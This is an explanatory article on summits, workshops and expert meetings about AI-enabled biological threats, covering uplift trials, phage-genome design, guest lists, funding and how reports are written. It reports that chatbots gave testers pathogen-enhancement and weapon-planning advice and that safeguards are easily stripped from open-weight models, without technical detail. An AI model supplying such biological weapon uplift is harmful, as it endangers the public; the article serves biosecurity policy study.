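# Biodefense summits and expert meetings on AI-enabled biological threats

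## What the meetings are for and how they began

Since 2023, AI companies, think tanks, foundations and governments have held summits, workshops and conferences on artificial intelligence and biological weapons. The organisers worry that an AI system could help someone start an outbreak, but hope that similar systems could help detect, treat or prevent one. People in the field call the whole subject AIxBio. Most of the gatherings are convenings, in which an organiser invites selected experts and officials and tries to bring them to a shared view or a set of recommendations. The meetings serve biosecurity, the prevention of deliberate or accidental biological harm, and biodefense, the work of detecting, countering and recovering from such harm.

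Developers, funders and governments have since done several of the things that such meetings recommended, but it is harder to tell whether they did so because of the meetings.

### Terms

Participants repeatedly discuss two kinds of AI system, which raise different worries. General-purpose models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are chatbots or agents that work across subjects, including biology. Biological design tools learn from biological data, such as DNA and protein sequences, and produce predictions or designs, for example of a protein or an entire genome.

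In *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences*, Carter, Wheeler and colleagues (2023) distinguished chatbots from design tools largely by who uses each. A chatbot is easy to use and could most help people who know little, by explaining published methods. A design tool takes expertise to run, but it might design a toxin, or one day a pathogen, that does not exist in nature. Carter and colleagues also expected developers to combine the two, with a chatbot interpreting a plain-language request and a design tool producing the design. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, warned the US Senate about both kinds of tool in November 2023, in testimony published as *Avoiding a Cautionary Tale*.

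Both are dual-use, meaning they can be used for good or harm. Brian Hie, a Stanford researcher who works on design tools, said the newest ones can generate proteins that might help fight cancer and could also create new toxins, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026).

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it. For example, a chatbot that repeats a textbook gives no uplift to someone who already owns the textbook.

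Synthesis screening means checking an order for synthetic DNA or RNA, and the customer who placed it, before the supplier makes and ships it. Carter and colleagues described the practice in 2023 as largely voluntary. By November 2026, Homeland Security News Wire was listing coverage of new US rules on such orders. An information hazard is true information whose spread could enable harm. A norm is a practice that actors expect of one another, whether or not a law requires it.

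### Why the subject produces meetings

Nobody has all the knowledge needed to judge the risk. Developers see new capabilities and new misuse before anyone else. In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on misuse of its models that included five biological cases, which the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson reviewed in *Anthropic Park*. Anthropic had banned the accounts and informed the government, and it withheld identities and some details. In a case that involved research on H5 bird flu, the company estimated that its model had given mainly clerical help. Virologists are the right people to check such an estimate, but those outside the company have only the passages Anthropic chose to publish.

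Governments have classified intelligence about who is seeking weapons and the power to make rules binding, which companies and academics lack, but they do not always have the scientists they need. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that the White House had removed the entire staff of its pandemic preparedness office, which it revived as Ebola spread in Africa that spring, and had shut a National Security Council unit for health security. Officials without their own scientists have to rely on outside experts.

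Some evidence cannot be published responsibly. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, was testing a chatbot for an AI company when it explained how to alter a known pathogen so that it would resist treatment. He told the *New York Times* that the chatbot was "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". He asked that the pathogen's name not be published, as the Greek outlet LiFO reported in *Τα AI chatbots μπορούν να περιγράψουν πώς φτιάχνονται βιολογικά όπλα*. His request made sense, but it left readers unable to check how dangerous the chatbot's answer was. Other specialists could check it if they heard it in private.

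The head of the AI team at SecureBio, a nonprofit that builds biological tests for AI models, left in 2026. SecureBio's farewell post, *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, named coordination as the one important task that the team had neither the position nor the resources to do on its own.

Organisers have six main aims, and a single meeting often pursues several of them.

- They want a shared picture of the threat. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasts of biological risk moved into a notably narrower range once the forecasters had seen new trial results and one another's estimates.
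- They want people to exchange sensitive findings in private. Many meetings adopt the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they heard but may not reveal who said it or who attended, so a tester like Relman can speak more freely.
- They want competitors to coordinate, because a company that pays for safeguards alone may lose ground to one that does not. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of rival AI developers, helped to fund a laboratory trial whose results bear on all of them.
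- They want agreed standards. The usual precedent is the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists settled on precautions for experiments that combined DNA from different organisms.
- They want defenders to get access to strong models, a theme of the summit that OpenAI hosted in 2025. Google DeepMind plans such access for Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, to which OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.
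- They want to give funders direction. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, drew one such lesson from helping to set up the laboratory trial: skilled staff, especially in operations, are scarcer than money.

### The start in 2023

In April 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, brought a small black box containing a dozen test tubes to a briefing for officials in a government building beside the West Wing of the White House. The tubes held ingredients that could start a pandemic if assembled correctly, and Casagrande told the officials that a chatbot had given him the recipe. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024) describes the briefing, and the accompanying podcast, Bloomberg's *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons*, gives the month. According to a later commentary by RAND, a US research institute,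 the chatbot had also produced ideas for planning an attack.

The briefing alarmed officials, according to Bloomberg's reporter, and by November Semafor was reporting that AI-assisted bioterrorism was a top concern at OpenAI and Anthropic. But it established much less as an experiment, because Casagrande ran a biosecurity research firm, Gryphon Scientific, and knew what to ask and which answers to trust. The box showed that an expert could use a chatbot's answers to obtain a set of ingredients. It did not show whether a novice could do the same, or whether either of them could manage the assembly. Experts still disagree on both points.

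Six months later the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, published the report by Carter and colleagues. They had interviewed more than 30 people in AI, biosecurity, biotechnology and the governance of new technology, and in August 2023 they held a virtual workshop to discuss preliminary findings with the interviewees and some other experts. They did not seek consensus. The findings draw on what the experts told them, but the recommendations are the authors' own. People lose this distinction when they cite such a report as what "the experts" want. The circle was also small, and the people thanked for comments on the report included a colleague of Casagrande's at Gryphon and staff at Google DeepMind.

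The report, which drew on a workshop, first recommended a permanent international "AI-Bio Forum". AI developers from industry and academia would meet there with biosecurity experts from government and civil society to share what they had learned about safeguards, look for emerging risks and establish global norms. The other recommendations covered faster national rule-making, wider use of existing safeguards, research on new ones, stronger checks at the point where a digital design becomes physical material, and AI tools for pandemic preparedness. NTI released the report in London alongside the British government's AI Safety Summit, according to its press release, *Urgent Steps Needed to Safeguard Rapidly Advancing AI-Bioscience Technologies*. NTI later set up such a forum itself.

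### The disputed evidence

Carter and colleagues found in 2023 that experts disagreed about how much risk the tools posed. Some interviewees doubted that a chatbot offered much more than a search engine or a video of someone doing the work. Little evidence was available then to test that doubt, and the evidence gathered since is mixed.

Active Site, a nonprofit in Massachusetts, ran the largest experiment on novices, a randomised trial, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work through five tasks without human guidance. Together, the tasks stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Seventy-six participants could use only the internet. The other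 77 could also use the then-leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core tasks.

Hong and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison supports only limited conclusions. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that they calculated the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a post hoc analysis, they pooled the data from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a modest hindrance, no effect and more than a doubling, but it makes a very large effect unlikely, at least for the models of mid-2025. The AI group had higher completion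 rates at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Active Site, in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, called the overall pattern a positive trend that fell short of statistical significance. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot.

Publishing the trial posed an information hazard, so an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security weighed the ethical risks before authorising publication. Two funders, the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the board, but neither had authority over the trial's design.

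One interpretation of the result was that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain only by doing and cannot get from text. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, tested this in November for SecureBio and RAND by re-examining the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They concentrated on choosing the right pieces of DNA from a list and the right method for joining them, a step that needs no manual skill. In the original count, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had chosen correctly, but many of the 56 had requested right and wrong pieces together. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 had used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more had used the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded at the bench, and 12 of them did.

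So the success rate at the hands-on step may have been as high as 41%, compared with the 21% that the original count implies. The higher figure is an upper bound, because people who chose well may also have been more careful workers. Still, it suggests that some failures came from the chatbots' advice, which was often wrong, rather than from the participants' technique. Developers can also fix bad advice more easily than poor technique. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and they suggest that a new trial could find greater uplift. Only a new trial can settle that, because old transcripts cannot show what novices would do with better answers.

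The main example for biological design tools is a set of viruses that infect bacteria and not people, called bacteriophages or phages. King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) reported in *Science* in August that they had used AI models to design complete phage genomes (*Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*). The models, named Evo, generate DNA sequences much as a chatbot generates text, and the team used a well-studied natural phage as the template. They tested 285 designs and found 16 that worked, according to Arc Institute's *How We Built the First AI-Generated Genomes*. Each working genome had between 67 and 392 mutations absent from its nearest natural relative.

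In 2023 Carter and colleagues thought it uncertain whether, or when, design tools could reliably design anything as complex as a pathogen. Sixteen successes in 285 attempts is not reliable, and a phage is among the simplest things that could count, but it now looks more likely that the tools will eventually be able to do this. The presenter of RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) called the result a powerful warning sign. Asimov Press' *AI-Designed Phages* notes that a Stanford group had already rearranged the genome of the same template phage by 2012, without AI, and the virus still worked. AI added designs that human engineers could not have reasoned their way to. The researchers made Evo 2 openly available. According to Stanford University (2026), they responded to safety concerns by saying that the world needs such tools against existing pathogens, and that people can build safety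 checks into an AI tool but not into evolution.

The case for alarm starts with the models' growing ability. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about troubleshooting experiments. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that leading human experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, while recent models working alone scored between 55% and 61%. Safeguards help only while they stay in place, and Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, said in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that her team had found it cheap and fairly trivial to strip them from models that anyone can download. She added that those models came close to the best commercial ones in ability.

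Guerra also said that getting information out of a model is only one small step toward an attack, since an attacker would still have to obtain materials, make and test an agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic say that the answers that alarmed Relman and other testers reflect public information and do not enable real harm, though the companies have an obvious interest in saying so. Some scientists add that tight limits on what models can do in biology would slow the search for medicines.

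Much of the dispute concerns a gap in scores on the same virology test. Novices with a chatbot's help scored 28%, about half of what the best models scored alone. If the gap exists because novices cannot ask good questions or recognise bad answers, better models may close some of it, and users who grow up with chatbots may close more. If it comes from something people learn only through lab work, it will last longer. The existing evidence rules out neither explanation, and it doesn't measure the whole path from a question to an attack. Guerra herself calls that end-to-end risk really hard to test.

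### Four questions about influence

Organisers are tempted to claim credit when a company or government adopts a measure soon after their meeting recommended it. Four questions help to judge whether the meeting influenced the decision.

1. Was the idea new there? Many DNA suppliers already screened orders when Carter and colleagues urged governments to require it. A later meeting that endorses screening may have strengthened the idea, but it did not originate it.
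2. Did the later actor cite the meeting? Hong and colleagues cite NTI's forum in their introduction, among the sources of concern about novices. That is a documented link, though a citation proves that they knew of the forum's work and no more.
3. Does the timing fit? NTI's report came out alongside the British summit of 2023, so it cannot have prompted the summit. Dates can also mislead in the other direction. The phage study appeared in *Science* in August 2026, but the team had posted it publicly the previous September, as Science News' *AI generated its first working genome* reported, and a meeting held in between could have been responding to it.
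4. Would it have happened anyway? OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tightened their precautions in 2025, and Hindustan Times reports that results like the virology scores influenced such decisions. If the scores would have been enough by themselves, a meeting held in the same months has a weak claim to the change, however closely its recommendations match what the companies did.

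## Who attends, who pays and who is absent

Who is invited to a meeting can largely determine what it concludes. In March 2026, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory that also works on biodefense, held a workshop for people from policy, the military, universities and technical fields. Buchanan, Graham and colleagues (2026) report in *Biosecurity 2026* that the participants were cautiously optimistic that the threat of bioterrorism would stay fairly low. They reasoned that terrorists with political goals want attacks that are immediately noticeable and easy to attribute, and outbreaks are usually neither. Apocalyptic groups may want mass death for its own sake, but the participants thought these groups were too small to build a usable weapon, even with AI.

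In September, Jason Hausenloy, policy lead at the Center for AI Safety, which develops tests for AI models, gave a very different forecast in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). He expected a shock in biology like the one Anthropic's Mythos model had caused in cybersecurity, and possibly "a real societal-scale bioweapon incident in the next year".

People who test AI models and people who study terrorist groups base their forecasts on different evidence. The testers see capabilities rising quickly, while the terrorism researchers see few groups that want a biological weapon. If a meeting invites only testers or only terrorism researchers, its participants will probably end up too alarmed or too relaxed about the threat.

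### The guest lists

Most organisers describe their guests by profession and publish few names. RAND and Helena, a US organisation that runs projects on global problems, held two workshops on reducing the risk and invited different kinds of people to each. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixed first group that included AI researchers, biotechnology leaders and ethicists. The second group had to turn the first group's ideas into policy. RAND, in an account with the same title, describes all 15 members of the second group by their policy expertise, so it is unclear whether any of them came from the AI and DNA companies that would have to carry out many of the measures.

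RAND had earlier worked with NTI on a workshop in Paris, alongside the AI Action Summit of February 2025. RAND's *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of participants and their sectors, and describes them as coming from "advanced industrial economies".

The largest of these meetings took place at Asilomar in California, the site of the 1975 conference on DNA research. *CNS Organizes Iconic Asilomar Conference on AI and WMD* (2026), from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, names the donor, and the programme, *Silicon, Swords, and Ploughshares* (2026), lists about 40 speakers and moderators. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, held a joint roundtable with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. The federation's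 *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) credits the institute with funding it.

OpenAI disclosed less about its summit guests than NTI did about its forum members. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) announced a summit for "a select group of government researchers and NGOs", while NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* lists each member who wanted their participation made public.

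| Organiser | Date and place | Size | Sectors | Payer | Names published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND and Helena | 14–15 January 2026, Washington | 22 | AI research, biotechnology and other industry, biosecurity, ethics, systems thinking | Not stated | None in RAND's summary |
| RAND and Helena | 7 May 2026, Washington | 15 | Biosecurity, health security, AI, national security and foreign policy | Not stated | None in RAND's summary |
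| RAND and NTI | 11 February 2025, Paris | About 25 | Government, industry, research institutions | Not stated | None in RAND's summary |
| James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies | 8–9 April 2026, Asilomar | Over 100 | AI companies, US national laboratories, foreign ministries, universities, nonprofits | George C. Lee II, a private donor | Speakers and moderators |
| NTI (standing forum) | First met in 2024 | More than 25 members | AI, DNA synthesis, biosecurity, research, philanthropy | Not stated | 19 members, by choice |
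| Federation of American Scientists and Future of Life Institute | 12 June 2025, Washington | Over 50 | Universities, industry, government | Future of Life Institute | Some government offices |
| OpenAI | July 2025 | Not stated | Government researchers, nonprofits | Not stated | None in the announcement |

### What each group brings and wants

The Asilomar organisers wanted companies to attend because AI developers see new capabilities first and decide who may use them, according to *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026).

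The companies also want to sell models to the people who develop medicines. OpenAI hoped its summit would deepen its partnerships with "the U.S. and aligned governments" and show how its models could help biodefense researchers, so some of its guests were also potential users of its products. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind jointly called for laws against AI-enabled bioweapons, according to Semafor's *AI executives make rare collective warning on bioweapons threat*.

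DNA synthesis companies control the step where a digital design becomes physical material. Several participants at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable thought screening at this step was among the most useful measures available. Companies that already screen have a reason to want the same rule for everyone, and to attend the meetings where experts discuss how strict it should be.

Academic biologists know which laboratory steps are hard, and they make many of the design tools. They usually want tools and data to stay open, because other scientists build on them. Steph Guerra of RAND told Axios that this openness worries her more than the work of drug companies, which already keep much of their data private. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), she proposes tiered access, which would reserve the most easily misused data for legitimate scientists.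 Academics would have to accept new checks on material they now use freely, so people meeting without them could easily underestimate the burden.

National laboratories have secure facilities and staff who can work with both classified information and private companies. Livermore and Sandia each sent a speaker to Asilomar, and OpenAI has worked with Los Alamos to study how AI might be used in a laboratory. Participants at Livermore's own workshop credited the national laboratories with connecting government, industry and science. That may well be true, but Livermore had an interest in that conclusion because it is a national laboratory itself.

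Security officials and analysts bring knowledge of who might want a weapon and how to trace an attack. Many also want to keep the United States ahead of China. Several participants at Livermore feared that China was developing the relevant technologies faster, and Buchanan and colleagues treat leadership in biotechnology as a source of military and economic advantage. Someone with that aim may resist limits on research that a public health expert would accept.

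Public health bodies have to respond to outbreaks whatever the cause, so they tend to want surveillance, vaccines and treatments that also work against natural diseases. They also know how such systems fail in practice. The Federation of American Scientists gives the example of BioWatch, a US programme meant to detect biological attacks on cities. Harmless microbes in the environment repeatedly set off false alarms, which made officials trust the programme less.

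Philanthropies pay for work that companies and governments neglect, and many care most about rare but catastrophic events. Some also join the discussion. For example, Claire Qureshi of Sentinel Bio, which helped pay for the laboratory trial with novices, is a member of NTI's forum.

### Who is missing

NTI's list is the best place to check for gaps because it includes each person's name and employer. The 19 people on it include James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, which makes synthetic DNA, and Conor Griffin of Google DeepMind. Andrew Hebbeler works for the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccines. Sella Nevo directs the RAND centre that ran the two workshops with Helena.

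This guest list is also more international than the others. Oyewale Tomori works at an African centre for the genomics of infectious diseases, and Ayodotun Bobadoye at the Global Emerging Pathogens Treatment Consortium. Suryesh Namdeo is at the Indian Institute of Science, and Ravi Panwar, a retired general, is at the United Services Institution of India. Lobna Ben Khelifa is at a university in Jordan, and Ayelet Berman is at one in Singapore. Weiwen Zhang runs a biosafety centre at Tianjin University in China, and Brian Tse leads Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation.

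Even so, several groups are hard to find there or at Asilomar.

Nobody on NTI's list or the Asilomar programme comes from a company such as DeepSeek, whose main models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have released some open-weight models, but they keep their strongest models on their own servers. The absence of companies like DeepSeek is a serious gap, because recommendations to monitor users or block dangerous answers do little about a copy running on someone else's computer.

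**Small academic toolmakers.** NTI has a working group on biological design tools, but the academics on its public list mostly work on biosecurity and policy. Scientists who build such tools are easier to find at technical conferences. *Biosecurity Safeguards for Generative AI*, a 2025 workshop at the large machine-learning conference NeurIPS, had the Stanford researcher Le Cong on its programme and gave researchers time to present their own work.

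**Public health workers.** NTI's members include a virologist and a vaccine funder, but nobody from a health ministry, a hospital or a local health department. The Asilomar speakers include nobody from a public health agency. Health security experts did attend RAND's second workshop, but advising on health policy is different from running a clinic during an outbreak. Participants at the Paris workshop suggested the World Health Organization as a place to coordinate, but the United States had withdrawn from it by the time of the Livermore workshop a year later.

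NTI has no members who clearly work in a low-income country. It has members from India, Jordan and Nigeria, but the World Bank classes all three as middle-income. The gap was wider at Asilomar, where the session on international perspectives had one speaker on South Asia, one on China and one on Europe and Russia, all of whom worked for American institutions.

Participants from different countries might recommend different measures. At a session described in Digital Watch's *Advancing Scientific AI with Safety Ethics and Responsibility*, participants argued that India's scientific institutions vary too much for a single central authority to oversee them. They wanted biosafety officers and information-security staff inside each institution to share the oversight. A group from countries with strong national regulators could easily overlook that problem.

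These gaps have some innocent explanations. The Paris workshop was about the government institutes that test AI models, and few poor countries have one. Small companies and university laboratories also lack a single body that could send a representative. Partly for that reason, participants at Livermore suggested creating a trade association for biotechnology companies. NTI has also tried to include more people in other ways, and in October 2026 it announced a dialogue between younger and older leaders, held with The Elders, a group of former heads of state and other public figures.

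### Does the same small circle attend everything?

No named critic appears to have published this complaint about the AIxBio meetings, but the programmes and author lists give it some support. Richard Johnson of OpenAI spoke at Asilomar in April 2026 and was on the June programme for the Atlantic Council's *Pandora's prompt*, a public meeting of the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense. Ryan Ritterson, a member of NTI's forum, and John Parachini of RAND were also on the June programme. Parachini had just written a research agenda with Rebecca Hersman, who spoke at Asilomar. *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* (Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini, 2026) presents that agenda, which is based on five further expert workshops.

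People also move between the organisations that hold meetings and those that receive the advice. Guerra told RAND that she worked at the White House and then built the US government's capacity to test AI models for security risks. She is now at RAND, where she helps to write up the workshops. Nicole Wheeler co-wrote NTI's 2023 report and belongs to its forum. She is now at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder.

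Organisers can reply that few people understand both fields. Jassi Pannu, who was due to speak at Stanford in November 2026, is one example. According to CISAC's *Biosecurity in an Age of AI* (2026), she is a professor at Johns Hopkins and directs frontier safety at a philanthropic research organisation. She has also advised the EU's AI Office, the US National Academies and the biodefense commission. An organiser who avoided everyone with such a record would lose some of the best-qualified people. The Livermore participants also found almost nobody trained to work between government and industry.

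The lists also overlap less than the complaint implies. None of the 19 people whom NTI names appears on the Asilomar programme. Google DeepMind is on both lists but sent a different person to each meeting. Unnamed guests may overlap more, but outsiders cannot check. On the available evidence, institutions return more often than individuals do.

Shared authorship matters most when someone counts recommendations. If five meetings call for DNA screening but the same few institutions helped to write all five reports, the agreement is weaker evidence than five separate judgements would be. For example, Aurelia Attal-Juncqua is the first author of both the Paris proceedings and those of the first RAND and Helena workshop. These two reports could agree partly because of how she and her colleagues summarise a discussion.

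### Do companies and donors shape the agenda?

Only two of the seven meetings in the table have a publicly stated payer. Other organisers describe their funding in more general terms. The biodefense commission calls itself "privately funded" in Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority*. RAND's *AI and Biosecurity* (2026) lists the donors behind its research on the subject, including a fund that gave on the recommendation of Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder. RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings. The list covers only RAND's research, and RAND does not state in its workshop summaries who paid for the workshops.

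A funder can influence a meeting without dictating its conclusions. Participants in the June 2025 roundtable received three papers beforehand. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which funded the roundtable, wrote the one on how to frame the risk, and staff at the Federation of American Scientists wrote the other two. The federation disclosed all of this, and Chaudhry is an expert on the subject, but the funder's employee still helped define the problem before the discussion began. The institute campaigns on the dangers of AI, so any bias would probably have made the participants more worried.

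Twist Bioscience and Aclid, which sells screening software, are sponsoring a conference planned for March 2027 at the University of Texas at Austin. Georgakopoulos-Soares's *AI, Genomics, and Biosecurity 2027* lists DNA synthesis screening among the conference's topics. The sponsorship raises a concern because both companies have a commercial interest in how governments regulate screening. They also know more about screening than almost anyone, and registration is open, so critics can attend.

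OpenAI had more control over its summit because it chose both the guests and the subject. NTI wrote that participants explored uses of OpenAI's models in biodefense, with "some exploration" of ways to reduce the risk of misuse. This suggests that the benefits got more attention than the dangers, though a phrase in a blog post is weak evidence of how participants spent the day.

Helena came closest to raising this criticism itself. The chairperson's statement from its 2023 meeting at the Rockefeller Foundation's centre in Bellagio, Italy, called for public-private task forces on AI. It warned of "undue influence and incentive misalignment" and advised governments to protect the task forces through their funding and structure. The advice concerned future government bodies, but it would also suit a privately funded meeting.

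The Asilomar conference is evidence against a strong version of the complaint. AI companies sent speakers, yet the organisers wrote afterwards that the industry had "often stopped short" of restricting its own valuable models. The organisers were free to criticise their guests, perhaps because a private donor had paid for the conference. One speaker was George Lee of Goldman Sachs, but the organisers did not say whether he was the donor.

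Experts may find it harder to stay independent as companies pay for more of the field. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI and Anthropic may put £200 million into Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab, twice the government's £100 million. Experts who work there will have reason to be careful about what they say about either company at the next meeting.

### Do closed doors prevent scrutiny?

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a published summary fairly reflects the discussion, because they do not know who objected to a recommendation or whether the objector knew more about it than the other participants. The Federation of American Scientists says that readers should not assume any participant endorses the policy options in its report. This is honest, but it leaves readers unsure how much support each option had.

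This criticism, too, comes mainly from comparing what organisers publish, but some experts at Livermore made a similar complaint about governments. They doubted official assessments of foreign weapons programmes because so little public information supported them. People asked to trust a private meeting on AI also have little public information to judge it by.

Organisers can reply that some findings are information hazards and that many officials cannot speak freely in public. At Bellagio, government participants spoke under the Chatham House Rule, while other experts publicly endorsed the resulting statement. Participants in the 2025 roundtable similarly suggested publishing general findings from AI tests and sharing sensitive details through protected channels.

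Experts can discuss much of this subject in public. At its June meeting, the biodefense commission put named staff from OpenAI and Anthropic on a panel about safety tests, safeguards and information hazards, and it later published its recommendations. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, have described the task of a planned workshop on AI-enabled biological agents before choosing the committee that will organise it. Speakers at public events probably hold back details that they would share in private, so these events cannot entirely replace closed meetings.

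The case for secrecy is strongest for technical findings and much weaker for funding. Disclosing who paid for a meeting, or which sectors declined to come, would not help anyone make a weapon. Whether to name guests is a harder question, because some people attend only on condition of anonymity. NTI let each member decide, and most agreed to be named.

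## How workshops and hearings produce recommendations

Readers need to know how participants' remarks became recommendations, even when the organiser names everyone who attended. Most organisers follow roughly the same steps. They choose a question, send out background papers, set ground rules, divide participants into small groups and test the proposals. Then they write, review and publish a report. Organisers control how the process begins and ends, while participants mostly control what happens in between.

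### From a question to a report

The question organisers ask limits the answers a meeting can give. Helena began a six-month analysis of biological risks in January 2023, the year of its Bellagio meeting, and an organiser that has done that much work already has a view of which risks matter. RAND and Helena asked the people they convened in 2026 to develop strategies for reducing the risk. A group with that task is unlikely to report that the risk is too small to need a strategy, even if some of its members think so.

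Background papers give people from different fields a common vocabulary, but they can also influence which threats participants worry about. The Center for Global Security Research (2026), part of the Livermore laboratory, prepared an annotated bibliography before its March 2026 workshop. Under a question about threats from other states, it listed a paper by Robert Kadlec, a former US health official, who argues that Covid-19 began with a laboratory escape. Scientists still dispute the pandemic's origin. A participant who had just read Kadlec might be readier to treat laboratory accidents as a matter of state responsibility. According to Attal-Juncqua and colleagues, RAND and NTI sent out questionnaires before their Paris workshop. Doing so lets organisers learn what participants think before the participants hear one another.

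Ground rules determine what participants can say and what organisers can publish. Under the Chatham House Rule, a report can include a participant's view but not identify the participant, so readers cannot tell whether the view came from a virologist or a lawyer. Organisers also have to keep hazardous details out of the published text. Livermore's summary is unclassified, and participants at the meeting drew on public US government assessments when they discussed which countries could make biological weapons. People without security clearances can join a discussion like that, but the industry experts there complained that classification kept them from data they needed to develop defences.

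Organisers often divide participants into small teams, since 50 people cannot draft a proposal together. Quieter people get more chance to speak in a team of four or five. But such a team may include only one person who knows how a DNA supplier or a hospital works, and the others are unlikely to notice if that person is wrong.

Participants test a proposal by asking what it depends on, how it could fail and what burdens it would place on other people. At Livermore, they tested a proposal for a White House office that would combine disease surveillance data from different agencies. Most wanted the office to control budgets so that agencies would carry out its decisions. Others replied that central budget control would not settle the conflict between preparing for attacks and preparing for natural outbreaks, and might weaken biodefense. Buchanan and colleagues printed the objection next to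 the proposal so readers can weigh both.

The organisers' staff usually write the report after the meeting. In condensing hours of discussion into a few pages, they tend to write "several", "many" or "broadly agreed" where a count would be more informative. In a room of 50, "several" could mean four people or fifteen. Staff can also record a remark that nobody contradicted as a point of agreement, although some of those who stayed silent may have been junior, tired or unsure.

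Reviewers can catch mistakes and remove hazardous details, but they can also ask for softer wording that obscures disagreements. Some reports get a lighter review than others. Livermore's published summary still has the words "Start here", apparently a leftover drafting note, at the end of its account of one panel.

RAND published its account of the January workshop on 20 May 2026, almost two weeks after the second workshop had met to discuss the results. Outside experts therefore had no chance to criticise the proposals before the policy experts began planning how to carry them out.

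### The two RAND and Helena workshops

RAND and Helena asked one group to come up with proposals and another to plan how to carry them out. According to Attal-Juncqua and colleagues, small teams worked in January on different parts of the risk chain, the series of steps and weaknesses that could lead from an AI model to biological harm. These parts included the models' abilities, weak points in infrastructure and supply chains, and gaps in governance.

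The teams could propose technical, policy, operational or organisational measures, which the organisers called mitigations. They sketched how to put the measures into practice and who would be responsible. They also identified what the measures depended on, how they might fail and what trade-offs they involved.

In May the second group assessed these measures and turned them into implementation plans. According to RAND, the group had to work out how to measure success, what resources a measure would need, whose cooperation it required, what had to happen first and what might get in the way.

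A hypothetical example shows how the two tasks differ. Suppose a team proposed managed access in January, under which a developer gives only users it has checked access to a tool's riskier functions. The team would note that this depends on a reliable way to confirm users' identities, and that it achieves little if anyone can download a model with the same functions. It would also consider that a legitimate scientist at a little-known university might wait weeks for approval.

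The policy experts in May would have to answer more practical questions, including whether the developer or a government agency would check users, who would pay the staff, and who would hear appeals from scientists the staff rejected. They would also need a way to tell whether the measure worked. Nobody can count the attacks it prevented, so they would have to track something else, such as how many fake applicants the staff catch in a test and how long real applicants wait. If they counted only approved users, the programme could look successful without making anyone safer.

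This division of labour is useful because people who design a safeguard are often poor judges of whether a legislature will fund it, and they have more reason to defend it than people who did not invent it. But because the policy experts started from the January results, a measure that no team had proposed then had little chance of getting a plan in May. They might also simplify a technical condition that the inventors considered essential.

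*Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, published in August (RAND, 2026), contains nine measures. Four of its authors had also written up the January workshop. RAND's announcement credits the research to its own centre and does not mention the workshops. The shared authorship suggests that the workshop discussions probably influenced the strategy, but it does not show which measures came from them.

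The strategy covers several stages of an attack:

- Three measures restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools. They include managed access and safeguards for models that anyone can download.
- One expands checks on customers and on products that someone could use to make a biological weapon.
- Three aim to deter attackers through early warning, attribution (working out who was responsible) and a fast response to outbreaks.
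- Two aim to detect misuse, by monitoring how people use AI models and by sharing warning signs among companies and governments.

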